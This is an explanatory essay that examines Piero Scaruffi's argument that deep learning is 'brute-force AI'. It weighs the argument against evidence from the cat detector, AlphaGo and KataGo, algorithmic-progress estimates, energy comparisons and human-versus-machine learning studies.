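# Piero Scaruffi's critique of deep learning as brute-force machine intelligence

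## What does Scaruffi mean by "brute-force A.I."?

Piero Scaruffi (born 1955) is an Italian-American cognitive scientist, cultural historian and critic. From 2012 on, he argued that the most celebrated results in artificial intelligence (AI) came from fast computers, large collections of examples and human engineering, and revealed very little about intelligence. He called this approach "brute-force A.I." His main target was deep learning, the technique behind the image recognisers and game-playing programs of the 2010s. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, uses the same technique and led him to change part of his view.

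Scaruffi worked in AI before he wrote about it. By his own account, he took a mathematics degree at the University of Turin in 1980, joined the Italian computer maker Olivetti in 1982, and in 1985 set up its Artificial Intelligence Center, with sites in Italy and California. (He dates the end of that job to 1995 in his CV and to 1991 in *My history before the Web*.) The center's 62 engineers worked on areas including neural networks and knowledge-based systems, which reason from rules that human experts supply. He was also a visiting scholar at Harvard in 1984 and at Stanford in 1995–96. His later books are mostly histories, on subjects such as rock music and Silicon Valley, and he approaches AI the same way, calling himself "a historian, not a futurist" in *The Preface to the Original Edition* (Scaruffi, 2018).

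Scaruffi's argument has three main versions. The earliest is a newsletter item, *Artificial Intelligence and Brute Force*, which responds to a June 2012 experiment where a large network learned to pick out cats in videos. The second is a book, *Intelligence is not Artificial* (Scaruffi, 2016), which he began in September 2013 and finished revising in June 2016. The third is a far longer edition of the book (Scaruffi, 2019), which he dates to 2018 in the online excerpts and to 2019 on the book's page.

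### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections, each with a number for its strength. The network receives a picture as a list of brightness values. Each unit adds up its inputs, weighted by the connection strengths, and passes a result on, until the last units give an answer such as "cat".

At the start the strengths are random and the answers are worthless. Training improves them. The program compares its answer with the correct one, computes an error E, works out for every strength w how E would change if w rose slightly, and then moves w a small step in the direction that lowers E:

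new w = old w − η × (∂E/∂w)

Here η sets the size of the step. Backpropagation, which became popular in 1986, finds all these derivatives in one backward sweep through the network. After very many such steps, the strengths are good enough to keep, and people can use the finished network on new pictures. This is called inference.

Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers, where each layer works on the output of the one before. Scaruffi explains it with a party game. One friend sees a picture and may give only a vague description to the next, who passes on a more precise one, and so on until the last friend says "zebra". (He also writes that the layers go from large features to small ones. It is the other way round: early layers respond to edges and the like, later ones to whole shapes.)

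Nearly all the computation in deep learning consists of multiplying and adding long lists of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed to draw images on screens, do thousands of these operations at a time. Their falling price is central to Scaruffi's argument.

### The argument

Scaruffi does not number his premises, but the newsletter and the chapter he calls "Brute-force A.I." contain four:

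1. The ideas are old. In 2012 he wrote that the field was still using concepts from the 1950s and 1960s and "just tweaking them a bit".
2. What changed was the supply of computing power and data. Thirty years earlier nobody would have tried to build such large networks, given what computers then cost.
3. What the machines do with this power is "number crunching", a clever way of sorting the items in a large dataset into classes.
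4. Human intelligence is something else.

Scaruffi concludes that a machine can match or beat people at a task without bringing anyone closer to an intelligent machine. Clocks keep time better than any human, and photocopiers make better copies, but nobody calls them intelligent.

The argument depends mostly on the last premise, which Scaruffi supports least. In the chapter he does little more than assert it. Elsewhere in the book he explains that people handle an endless variety of tasks, learn quickly, have common sense and have bodies. He says he will be more impressed when a robot dribbles a football better than Lionel Messi than he was when a computer won at chess.

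The more original part of Scaruffi's argument is his claim that cheap computing made AI research worse. Researchers in the 1960s had to invent creative models because their machines were slow, he argues, and faster machines removed that motive. Similarly, if cars, drivers and petrol cost next to nothing, nobody would plan a delivery route. People would send the same goods with many drivers and count on one of them arriving. This reasoning explains the odd claim in his preface that real progress in AI since its founding has been "negligible", and that one reason is the improvement of computers.

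Scaruffi blames incentives for people's exaggerated beliefs about AI. News media need sensational stories to make money, and academics increasingly want to turn their research into Silicon Valley start-ups. Excitement also attracts funding. Scaruffi says the inventor Ray Kurzweil's exuberant 1999 book on thinking machines helped many AI scientists get grants, whereas the physicist Steven Weinberg's sober 1993 book failed to win political support for a giant particle accelerator. These incentives explain how exaggeration could arise, but not which claims were exaggerated. Scaruffi has some decent examples of those. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin promised self-driving cars for the general public within five years. Scaruffi mocked the promise in 2016, and the public still didn't have the cars at the end of 2017.

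In *Brute-force A.I*, Scaruffi (2018) reports a complaint by John McCarthy, who organised the first AI conference in 1956, that once AI solves a problem, people stop counting the solution as AI. Scaruffi thinks the public is right to do so, because each time people looked at the solution, they found nothing special in it, only a great deal of fast calculation. He argues that if 1+1=2 does not count as AI, playing chess does not either.

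The brute-force argument belongs to the first of five reasons Scaruffi's preface gives for not fearing AI, which is that most of its achievements are unimpressive on inspection. The second is that most of the apparent intelligence of machines comes from the orderly surroundings that humans build for them. The other three are that other periods of history also saw accelerating progress, that non-human intelligence has always been around us, above all in animals, and that he worries more about the future of human intelligence than about that of machines. Someone could reject the brute-force argument and still accept these last three. Scaruffi also wants robots to look after the old and do dangerous work, and his stated fear is that intelligent machines "will not come soon enough".

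### Not exhaustive search

Scaruffi applies the phrase "brute force" to chess programs, search engines that index millions of web pages, and neural networks, all of which need a lot of computation or data. His usage is much broader than the one in computer science textbooks, where "brute force" means trying every possibility. Others use the phrase just as loosely. Nielsen, a scientist and writer, has described both search and learning as "brute force computation".

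Deep learning cannot be brute force in the textbook sense of trying every possibility. Even if each connection could have only two strengths, a network with a billion connections, about the size of the one in the cat experiment, would have 2 to the power of a billion possible versions. That number has about 300 million digits, and no computer could try them all. Training works because the derivative shows which way to adjust the connections at each step. Scaruffi's complaint must therefore be about the amount of computation and the lack of new ideas.

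### Did only computing power change?

Scaruffi's own chronology weakens the claim that the ideas date from the 1950s and 1960s. The 2012 newsletter ends with a list of later inventions: Hopfield's networks (1982), the Boltzmann machine (1985), backpropagation (1986) and deep belief networks (2006). The 2016 book adds others, including the rectified linear unit, which he credits to Yoshua Bengio in 2011. This simple rule for a unit's output keeps the training signal from fading as it passes back through many layers. The Toronto network that transformed image recognition in 2012 used it, so by his dating at least one important part of that network was only a year old.

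By 2016 he had improved the claim, writing that many scientists contributed to deep learning but that the decisive difference between 1986 and 2006 was Moore's Law, the steady fall in the cost of computing. In the 2018 text he went further, arguing that GPU experiments by Andrew Ng at Stanford (2009) and by Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland (2010) had shown that well-known problems could be solved with enough processing and data "without any theoretical improvement".

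Rich Sutton, a prominent AI researcher who specializes in learning by trial and error, describes the field in much the same way but draws the opposite lesson. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which does not mention Scaruffi, looks back over 70 years of research in chess, Go, speech and vision. In each field, researchers built in human knowledge of the subject. This helped for a while and then stalled, and general methods that could absorb more computation overtook it. Sutton argues that search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit. He advises researchers to stop building in our ideas of how we think, because the contents of minds are too complex, and to build systems that can discover such things for themselves.

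Scaruffi and Sutton agree on most of the history. Scaruffi records that search engines made expert systems pointless, and that programs treating a text as an unordered bag of words did better than ones built on grammar. They disagree about the value of the creative models of the 1960s. Scaruffi considers them a lost art, while Sutton thinks the habit of building them flattered researchers and held the field back. The record Sutton cites is strong evidence for his view, since the creative models had decades to prove better and did not. But Scaruffi could accept all of that evidence about what works and still deny that the successful methods are intelligent.

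Neither account establishes how much the better methods contributed. Researchers have since tried to measure this, usually by calculating how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same result. If it needs a tenth as much, the gain is tenfold.

Scaruffi was mainly concerned with image recognition. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that the computation needed to match the Toronto network of 2012 in that field fell 44-fold by 2019. That is hard to reconcile with "without any theoretical improvement", at least for the years in which he was writing.

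For language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated the gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), though they judged that growth in computation had probably contributed more in recent years. To find the sources of that gain, Gundlach and colleagues removed one improvement at a time from small networks and measured the effect. Most improvements yielded less than a twofold gain, and all those tested yielded less than tenfold together.

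The large exception was the Transformer, a network design from 2017 that relates all the words of a passage to one another at once, whereas its predecessor, the LSTM, went through them in order. The Transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the scale of 2023 gives a factor of 352. Together, the Transformer and a better rule for dividing computation between the size of the network and the amount of text make up 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, counted in logarithms because gains multiply. The extrapolation is long, since it starts from networks of at most 29 million connections. If it holds, the yearly figures are misleading, because one idea whose benefit increases as computers grow can look like a steady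 flow of new ideas, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains.

This result partly supports Scaruffi and partly counts against him. Computation was essential, since the Transformer's advantage is modest on small machines. But the older design would have achieved far less with the same computation, so the new idea was essential too. Because each made the other more valuable, the credit can't be cleanly divided between them.

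The performance of the best language models still depends more on computation than on better methods. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Over that period, methods shared across the industry became 7.5 times more efficient, while the computation behind the best models grew about 5,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the growth in computation was about four times the gain from shared methods, and Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to computation. Computation matters less at lower levels of performance, where the amount the main developers needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold.

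Their data stop early in the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. According to an August 2025 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, these models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some tests. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho guessed that better software cuts the computation needed for a given ability about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Ho suspects that much of this gain comes from better training data, which would fit Scaruffi's explanation, since data is half of it. All of these figures are uncertain, and the four estimates of the yearly rate that Tadepalli (2026) pools in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* differ by an order of magnitude.

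Scaruffi was broadly right that most of AI's progress came from computing power, though wrong that all of it did. He could fairly add that the Transformer uses computers better but contains no theory of intelligence. The remaining dispute is over his last premise.

### Can the method show that a result is not intelligent?

Sutton recalls that when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess objected that brute-force search was not a general strategy and was not how people played. Scaruffi's chapter makes both objections without separating them, though they deserve different answers.

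A network's unlikeness to people is weak evidence that it lacks intelligence. Scaruffi concedes that whether the human mind works like these networks "is debatable", so he cannot rest his case on a known difference. He also admires the roundworm for what it recognises with 302 neurons, which suggests that a simple mechanism does not rule out intelligence. The comparison of chess with 1+1=2 proves too much, because every computer program is mathematics on a fast machine. If that ruled out intelligence, no computer could ever be intelligent, and Scaruffi does not believe this. In presenting the expanded edition, he says he sees nothing wrong with truly intelligent machines "if we could make them".

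The complaint about generality is a better one, because how a system reaches its answers is evidence of how it will handle new questions. A search engine can tell you how to fix a tap because somebody once wrote it down, so you can predict that it will fail where nobody has, however good its answers have been so far. Scaruffi makes a similar point about software that reads printed text: bend the corner of the page, he says, and it goes berserk, while any human reads on. To call systems "brute force" in this sense is to predict that, because they are built from computation and examples, they will stay narrow, need far more experience than an animal or a child, and break when conditions change. Inspecting how the systems work can make this prediction plausible, but only their behaviour can confirm it. Scaruffi's main examples were the network that found cats and AlphaGo, which beat a champion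 at the board game Go in 2016.

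## Do the cat detector and AlphaGo support his argument?

### The cat detector

In 2012, building a face detector normally meant collecting thousands of pictures and labelling each one as containing a face or not. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) asked whether a network could learn to detect faces without labels. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a nine-layer network with a billion connections to rebuild each frame from the network's internal features, while keeping most of those features close to zero. The error was the difference between the rebuilt frame and the original, so the frames needed no labels.

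After training, the researchers ran labelled test pictures through the network and looked for the single unit whose output best separated cats from everything else. The best one was right 74.8% of the time. That is only ten percentage points better than always answering "no", which would have scored 64.8% because that share of the test pictures had no cat in them. The researchers also picked the cut-off that worked best on those same pictures, which inflates the result a little. The best face unit did better, at 81.7%. When they removed the frames with faces from the training set and trained the network again, that accuracy fell to 72.5%, so the network had learned about faces from seeing them.

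Scaruffi greatly overstates the effort the cat detector required. He wrote in 2012 that the computers "took a few years to recognize a cat", and in the later book he changed this to "a few months". Training took three days, so if "a few" means three, the first figure is too high by a factor of about 365 and the second by about 30. He also described 16,000 processor cores in 1,000 machines as "16,000 of the fastest computers in the world". He contrasted this with a kitten that recognises a cat in a split second, but that compares the time the network took to learn with the time the kitten takes to recognise a cat. Once trained, the network also needed only a moment for each new picture.

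These mistakes don't undermine his main reading of the experiment. Le and colleagues suspected that earlier networks had learned only simple features, such as edges, partly because researchers had kept their networks and datasets small, so they enlarged both. Their most useful result owed more to size than to learning from unlabelled pictures. On a test with about 22,000 kinds of object, the network named 15.8% of pictures correctly, against 9.3% for the best earlier system. When trained only on labelled pictures, without the YouTube frames, it still reached 13.6%. So about two-thirds of the gain came without the unlabelled learning that the experiment was meant to demonstrate.

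Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, soon trained networks of this size in a couple of days on three machines with four GPUs each. That is about six machine-days, compared with 3,000 for the original. Their best cat unit scored 73.0% and their best face unit 88.2%. Andrew Ng worked on both projects, so this was not an independent check. The rapid drop in machine-days fits Scaruffi's story well. However, they also trained a network six times larger, and its best units were worse at detecting faces, bodies and cats, which doesn't fit his story. Coates and colleagues suggested that networks of that size might need new algorithms.

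### Cheques, bent pages and handwriting

Scaruffi also listed failures of machine vision. Besides the bent page that defeats text-reading software, he complained that no machine could read cursive handwriting, and that his bank's cash machine could not read the amounts on many of his cheques, sixty years after the first networks that recognised numbers. He granted that image and speech recognition had improved significantly. But he was unimpressed by a program that captioned a photograph as a group of men playing frisbee, since any person would also see that the men were young.

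Scaruffi's complaint about cheques fits one bank's machine better than the technology as a whole. Yann LeCun and colleagues reported in 1998 that their neural network was already reading several million cheques a day, although people handled the doubtful ones. His other two examples are out of date, since current general-purpose models can transcribe a photograph of a curled page and most everyday handwriting, though they still have trouble with faded or unusual handwriting. This matters for his argument because the improvement came from larger networks and more examples, the approach he was criticising.

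### How AlphaGo chose a move

A Go player typically has about 250 legal moves per turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are around 10^360 possible games. No computer can search them all. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) used two kinds of network to avoid most of that search.

AlphaGo's policy network estimates which moves are worth considering. It learned from 160,000 games by strong players on an online server, until it could predict the human's move 57% of the time. A copy then played against earlier versions of itself and learned to favour moves that led to wins. The value network estimates who will win from a given position. It learned from 30 million positions, each taken from a different game that the program played against itself.

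During a match, AlphaGo combined these networks in a tree search, which repeated the following steps until it was time to move:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the moves with the highest Q + u. Q is the average result so far of trying that move. The bonus u is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is how often the search has tried it. Likely moves therefore get attention early, and the bonus fades as the search tries them.
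2. On reaching the edge of the part already explored, add the new position and use the policy network to set P for each move from there.
3. Score the position in two ways, with the value network and with a very fast game played out to the end, and average the two scores.
4. Update Q and N for every move along the path.

AlphaGo then played the move it had tried most often. It beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. Silver and colleagues report that it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in that match than IBM's Deep Blue had in its chess match against Garry Kasparov. "Brute force" therefore describes Deep Blue's search much better than AlphaGo's, although AlphaGo's training did use large amounts of data and computation.

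People supplied much of AlphaGo's knowledge of Go. Besides the game records, they designed the inputs, which included whether a "ladder" (a standard capturing sequence) would work, and the patterns that guided the fast simulated games. The policy network that imitated humans also worked better in the search than the copy that had improved through self-play, although the copy won more than 80% of their direct games. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because humans consider a more varied set of good moves. In 2016 Scaruffi could fairly say that AlphaGo depended on human expertise.

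A year later much of that expertise turned out to be unnecessary. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and used no human games or hand-made features. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. People still gave it the rules, the shape of the board, the knowledge that a rotated board is equivalent to the original, and the learning method.

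### Could anyone else repeat it?

Scaruffi's (2018) footnote *Between Fatima and AlphaGo*, which names AlphaGo only in its title, takes up a distinction from a 2010 book by Paul Nunez. Different teams in different places get the same result in a Type 1 experiment and conflicting results in a Type 2 experiment. Scaruffi adds a Type 3, which other scientists cannot repeat at all, and says that too much of AI falls between Types 2 and 3. He compares this to Fatima in Portugal, where tens of thousands of people gathered in October 1917 because three children had foretold an appearance of the Virgin Mary. By his account, they saw the sun come out after rain, and word of a miracle spread around the world. He thinks bloggers spread news of AI in the same way, and that the laboratory should have to prove that its machine can repeat the feat at will.

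The demand is reasonable, and in 2016 nobody outside DeepMind, AlphaGo's developer, could run the program. But the evidence was already much better than at Fatima. The match against Fan Hui had an impartial referee, and DeepMind published every move of the five formal games and reported that AlphaGo lost two of the five informal ones.

Independent teams have since repeated the result using the later self-play method, which makes superhuman Go a Type 1 result by Scaruffi's definition. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that Facebook's ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Leela Zero was trained over several years on computers across the internet. Wu (2019) presented KataGo in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo after training for 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs,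 and Wu released the code, the data and the trained networks.

KataGo is also relevant to the charge of brute force, because it needed only about a fiftieth of ELF OpenGo's computation. Some of Wu's improvements would apply to other problems, but others were specific to Go. For example, he trained the network to predict who would own each point of the board at the end of the game, which gives it feedback on where it went wrong as well as on whether it lost. These ideas about Go still saved a great deal of computation, which is a modest exception to Sutton's advice against building in human knowledge.

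### The energy comparison

Scaruffi estimates that AlphaGo's 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs used 440,000 watts, while a human brain uses 20. His total implies 200 watts per chip and a ratio of 22,000, which he rounds to 20,000. He writes "watts per hour", but a watt is already a rate, one joule per second, so the unit should be watts. This error doesn't affect the ratio.

The choice of hardware affects the comparison with the brain. The 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs were the largest set-up in a test of how AlphaGo's strength grew with more chips. The version that played Fan Hui used 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs, and the one that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 used 48 of Google's own chips for neural networks, called TPUs. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, chart the rated power of these versions at just over 40,000 watts and about 10,000 watts. These figures are not measurements,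 and they seem to leave out the ordinary processors, since 176 GPUs alone would draw about 40,000 watts. By these ratings, the version that beat Lee Sedol used about as much power as 500 brains. AlphaGo Zero played on four TPUs, which would use as much as about 40 brains if each chip had a similar rating.

Scaruffi proposes a match in which both sides get 20 watts. A human would surely have won it in 2016. The outcome is less clear with AlphaGo Zero. Without search, its network had a rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the full AlphaGo system that beat Fan Hui. Choosing a move without search takes one pass through the network, while in training the program ran 1,600 simulations for each move.

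He then suggests that a machine able to do everything else a Go master can do, such as driving, cooking and chatting about literature, might need more than the 15 terawatts that all nations together consume. Fifteen terawatts would run about 34 million AlphaGo-sized systems at 440,000 watts each. He would therefore reach that total only if a person had about 34 million skills and each skill needed its own system, with all of them running at once.

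This argument is wrong about general-purpose models. The same network can translate a letter and discuss a novel, so a new skill doesn't need a new machine. In an August 2025 study of its own data centres, Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. That is 864 joules, about what a brain uses in 43 seconds. If the answer saves someone a minute of thought, the machine has used less energy than the brain would have. Long tasks, where a model works for hours, use far more energy than the median prompt, and a chatbot can't do physical tasks such as cooking. But a model's energy use depends on how much people use it, and hardly at all on how many skills it has.

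Scaruffi leaves out the energy used in training. At his figure of 200 watts, a chip uses as much energy in a year as a brain does in ten. The networks that played Fan Hui trained for about 29 days on 50 GPUs, which is four chip-years, or 40 brain-years, without counting the computers that generated the self-play games. Wu puts the main Go run of AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, at about 41 chip-years (410 brain-years) and KataGo's at 1.4 (14 brain-years). A professional in his thirties has spent thirty-odd brain-years learning Go and everything else he knows. Scaruffi would have had a stronger case with training energy than with the power used in play, at least until KataGo, although a trained network, unlike a Go master, can be copied.

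### Other games and other boards

Scaruffi writes, "What else can AlphaGo do besides playing Go? Absolutely nothing." He is right about AlphaGo, but AlphaZero partly answers his criticism. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that a single learning method, given only the rules, reached superhuman strength within 24 hours at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), and beat a world-champion program in each. But the method produced a different network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. Each network was therefore as narrow as AlphaGo, even though the same method worked for all three games.

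Scaruffi (2018), in *Artificial Shallow Intelligence*, argues that a program can hardly be called intelligent if it beats the world champion on a 19×19 board but needs thousands of new examples before it can play on a different board. A human who has learned on one size can at least play on another straight away. The objection was correct for AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, whose networks accepted only a 19×19 grid, and Wu notes that almost all the major reproductions had the same restriction.

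Wu varied the board size and some of the rules while training KataGo, and a single network learned to play on boards from 9×9 to 19×19. AlphaGo's restriction to one board size was therefore a design choice and not a limit of deep learning. Scaruffi could reply that he meant a change the program had not met before, and KataGo had practised on the smaller boards.

Wang and colleagues came much closer to that test, and their result favours him. They trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs beat it easily. It leads KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, which KataGo then fails to save from capture. Such positions are legal and fairly simple, but unlike those KataGo usually met when it played itself.

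More computation helped only partly. When KataGo searched 10 million positions before every move, far more than it needs to surpass any human, it still lost 72% of its games against the attacker. Training it on such games did not remove the underlying weakness, and the attacker's strategy also worked on other superhuman Go programs.

The attackers could query KataGo's network as often as they liked while they trained against it, an advantage no human opponent has had over a champion. A similar search of a human brain might find blind spots too. But once the attackers' program had found the strategy, human experts learned it and consistently beat superhuman programs without help from a computer.

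## Do machines learn and cope with everyday life worse than children and animals?

Scaruffi thinks machines are less intelligent than most animals, and his favourite evidence is how few examples animals need to learn from. A mouse learns what a cat looks like, he writes, even though its neurons communicate through slow chemical signals. A child who has seen and tasted a few cakes can recognise the next one, while a deep-learning system needs thousands or even millions of pictures. People can learn a new game by hearing a friend describe it and watching it a couple of times. Someone who has seen only 10 or 20 aeroplanes, all intact, could recognise pieces of a crashed airliner in the sea.

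He runs three claims together in these comparisons:

1. Machines need more examples than people and animals do.
2. Machines learn in a different way.
3. Machines are therefore not intelligent.

Researchers have measured in some detail how many examples learning takes. It is harder to compare how machines, children and animals learn, and whether a difference in either respect matters for intelligence depends on what one means by the word.

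### What a child knows about cake

Scaruffi complains that AI researchers ignore what psychologists have found about categories. In the 1950s Jerome Bruner held that a category is defined by a set of features that all its members have and nothing else has. Eleanor Rosch argued in the 1970s that people compare a thing with a prototype, or typical example, which is why a robin seems more of a bird than a penguin does. George Lakoff added that categories depend on people's bodily experience, and Frank Keil added that they depend on beliefs about causes. In one of Keil's experiments, children heard about a raccoon that doctors had altered to look exactly like a skunk. Most of the youngest called it a skunk, but older children said it was still a raccoon.

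Lakoff and Keil support the claim that machines learn differently. A child knows that cake is sweet, that somebody baked it, and that a cake iced to look like a handbag is still a cake. A network trained only on labelled pictures learns only from appearances, and it uses even those differently from people. Scaruffi cites a 2013 paper in which Christian Szegedy and others changed pictures too slightly for people to notice, yet a network misidentified what was in them.

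Rosch's theory helps him less, because some networks work much as it describes. In 2017 Jake Snell, Kevin Swersky and Richard Zemel trained a network to turn any picture x into a list of numbers f(x). For a new category with n example pictures, their program averages the lists to get a prototype:

c = (f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)) / n

The program then assigns each new picture to the category with the nearest prototype. Given five pictures of each of five kinds of thing absent from its training, it sorted new pictures correctly about 68% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A child would do much better. Still, the program needed only five pictures of each new kind, rather than thousands, once it had trained on 38,400 pictures of other things.

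### Minutes against hours

Scaruffi cites the best-known measurement of the gap. Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, recruited 127 people online and had each of them play one of four old video games for at least 15 minutes. The players knew only which keys to use. The researchers compared their scores with those of a network that learned the same games by reinforcement learning, after it had played for 46, 115 and 920 hours.

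In all four games, people passed the network's 115-hour score within a few minutes. In three of them, they reached the level of DeepMind's professional games tester, who had practised for two hours. Scaruffi reports that people need a few minutes to match the program, which needs hundreds of hours. This is true for Frostbite and Venture, where people overtook even the fully trained network, but in Amidar and Stargunner the fully trained network was better than they were.

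Tsividis and colleagues call the comparison with the early scores unfair because people start with a working visual system, while the network has to learn to see from scratch. The scoring also slightly favors the players, because each player's score is their best so far, while the tester's is an average over many games.

The researchers also tested why people learn so quickly. In Frostbite, the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. New players averaged 356 points in their first game. Blurring the birds and fish beyond recognition made no significant difference, with an average of 417. Reading the manual first raised the average to 1,848, and watching 86 seconds of someone else's game raised it to 1,144. So Scaruffi is right that people learn a game from a description or from watching. The benefit of the manual also suggests that players build a model of the rules, since the manual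 gave them no moves to copy.

Much of the human advantage over learning programs comes from what people know before they start. MIT Technology Review (2018) reports an experiment by Dubey and others, who disguised the ladders, keys and enemies in a game and changed things like the effect of gravity. People needed a minute to finish the original game but over 20 minutes once enough of these clues were gone, while learning programs were mostly unaffected.

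The trained network was also brittle. Lake, Ullman and colleagues point out in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) that changing the objects' colour or the goal would ruin its play until somebody retrained it. A person could attempt a new goal, such as losing as slowly as possible or finishing with exactly 300 points, without retraining.

Later systems closed much of the gap. According to *AI Games*, a set of course slides, a network called Rainbow needed about 83 hours of play to match an average human. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues presented EfficientZero, whose median score across 26 Atari games beat the human benchmark after two hours of play, the same time DeepMind's tester had practised. EfficientZero also learned to see in those two hours, though it still did badly at Frostbite. It learns a model of how each game responds and uses it to plan its moves, which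 is closer to how people seem to play than the older networks' approach was.

A more old-fashioned program did about as well as people. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), which Tsividis also worked on, describes EMPA, a system that forms explicit theories of a game, explores to test them and uses them to plan. Across 90 games, it learned faster than people in about two-thirds and slower in the rest, while two deep-learning systems were orders of magnitude slower. This is good evidence for Scaruffi's suspicion that AI researchers gave up too quickly on programs that represent knowledge explicitly.

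Scaruffi proposes what he calls "smart, not deep, learning". He would test for it by giving a Go program limited knowledge of past games and a limited number of steps per move, then seeing whether it still plays well. AlphaGo Zero played well even without search, so it comes close to meeting the limit on steps, but it fails the limit on experience because it learned from millions of games against itself. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would finish only about 180,000. Scaruffi adds that a machine that passed his test would probably wake up at night and write a poem, but he doesn't explain why good play from little experience would lead to that.

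### Games that nobody has explained

Scaruffi wrote that neural networks "are incapable of doing anything that they were not trained to do". ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games launched in March 2026, tests this claim. Each game takes place on a 64×64 grid and has no instructions, so the player has to discover what the moves do and how to win. Later levels combine the rules in harder ways.

The score depends on how many moves the player needs. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, a machine that takes a moves on a level for which people needed h scores

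(h / a)²

up to a limit of 115%. A machine that takes twice as many moves as people therefore gets only 25% for that level.

ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that the model scored 99.9% on unpublished games. It used fewer moves than the median tested person on 96% of levels. It also wrote down the rules of each game as logical statements and invented a shorthand for planning, so a system built on deep learning produced the kind of explicit knowledge whose loss Scaruffi regretted.

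Astra scored 99.9% only with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. With the standard software, which keeps only the notes the model writes, it scored 62.7%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect in an earlier model. The gap remained in December, when GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its reasoning preserved and 70.3% with the standard software, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard software with 81.2%. The higher scores seem the fairer comparison with people, who don't lose their train of thought between moves.

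The model made few moves, but the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that part of the test, according to *Schema* (2026). Tsividis and colleagues paid their players between $2 and $4. The model also reasons at length before it acts, so it meets Scaruffi's limit on experience much better than his limit on steps.

### Evolution, childhood and the prompt

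Language is where machines still need far more examples. GPT-3, the 2020 model that preceded ChatGPT, trained on 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), as Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, recounts. That is roughly 225 billion words. Alex Warstadt and colleagues, who run a contest called BabyLM, estimate that a child hears at most about 100 million by the age of 13, so GPT-3 had over 2,000 times as much. (Scaruffi exaggerates from the other side when he says that children learn a language "in a few months". It takes them years.)

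The BabyLM contest limits entrants to training on about as many words as a child hears. In 2023 its tests mostly covered grammar and sentence meaning, and the best networks scored higher than some models trained on trillions of words. A network can therefore learn a good deal of grammar from that much text. Larger models seem to use most of their extra text to learn other things, such as knowledge of the world.

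One reply to Scaruffi is that evolution has trained animals in advance. Laboratory mice that have never met a cat avoid its smell, so his mouse didn't have to learn everything it knows about cats. But the human genome has about 3 billion letters, which hold about 0.75 gigabytes at two bits each, while GPT-3's 175 billion connection strengths take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. A genome has no room for anything like a trained network's store of facts, though it can pass on a plan for a brain, a few ready-made reactions and a good way of learning. So the reply explains why animals need few examples, but if evolution gave them a better way to learn, Scaruffi is right that they have one.

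A stronger reply is that he compares the child and the network at the wrong stages. The child has had years of practice at seeing before the first cake, while the network starts with random connection strengths. A trained language model can learn something new from its prompt, the text a user gives it, without changing those strengths. The researchers who built GPT-3 showed it one worked example, a made-up word with a definition and a sentence that used it. They then gave it only the definition of a new word, "farduddle", which means to jump up and down really fast, and it wrote a sensible sentence using the word. This learning is temporary, however. The model loses the word by the next conversation unless other software saves it, whereas the child still knows what cake is a year later.

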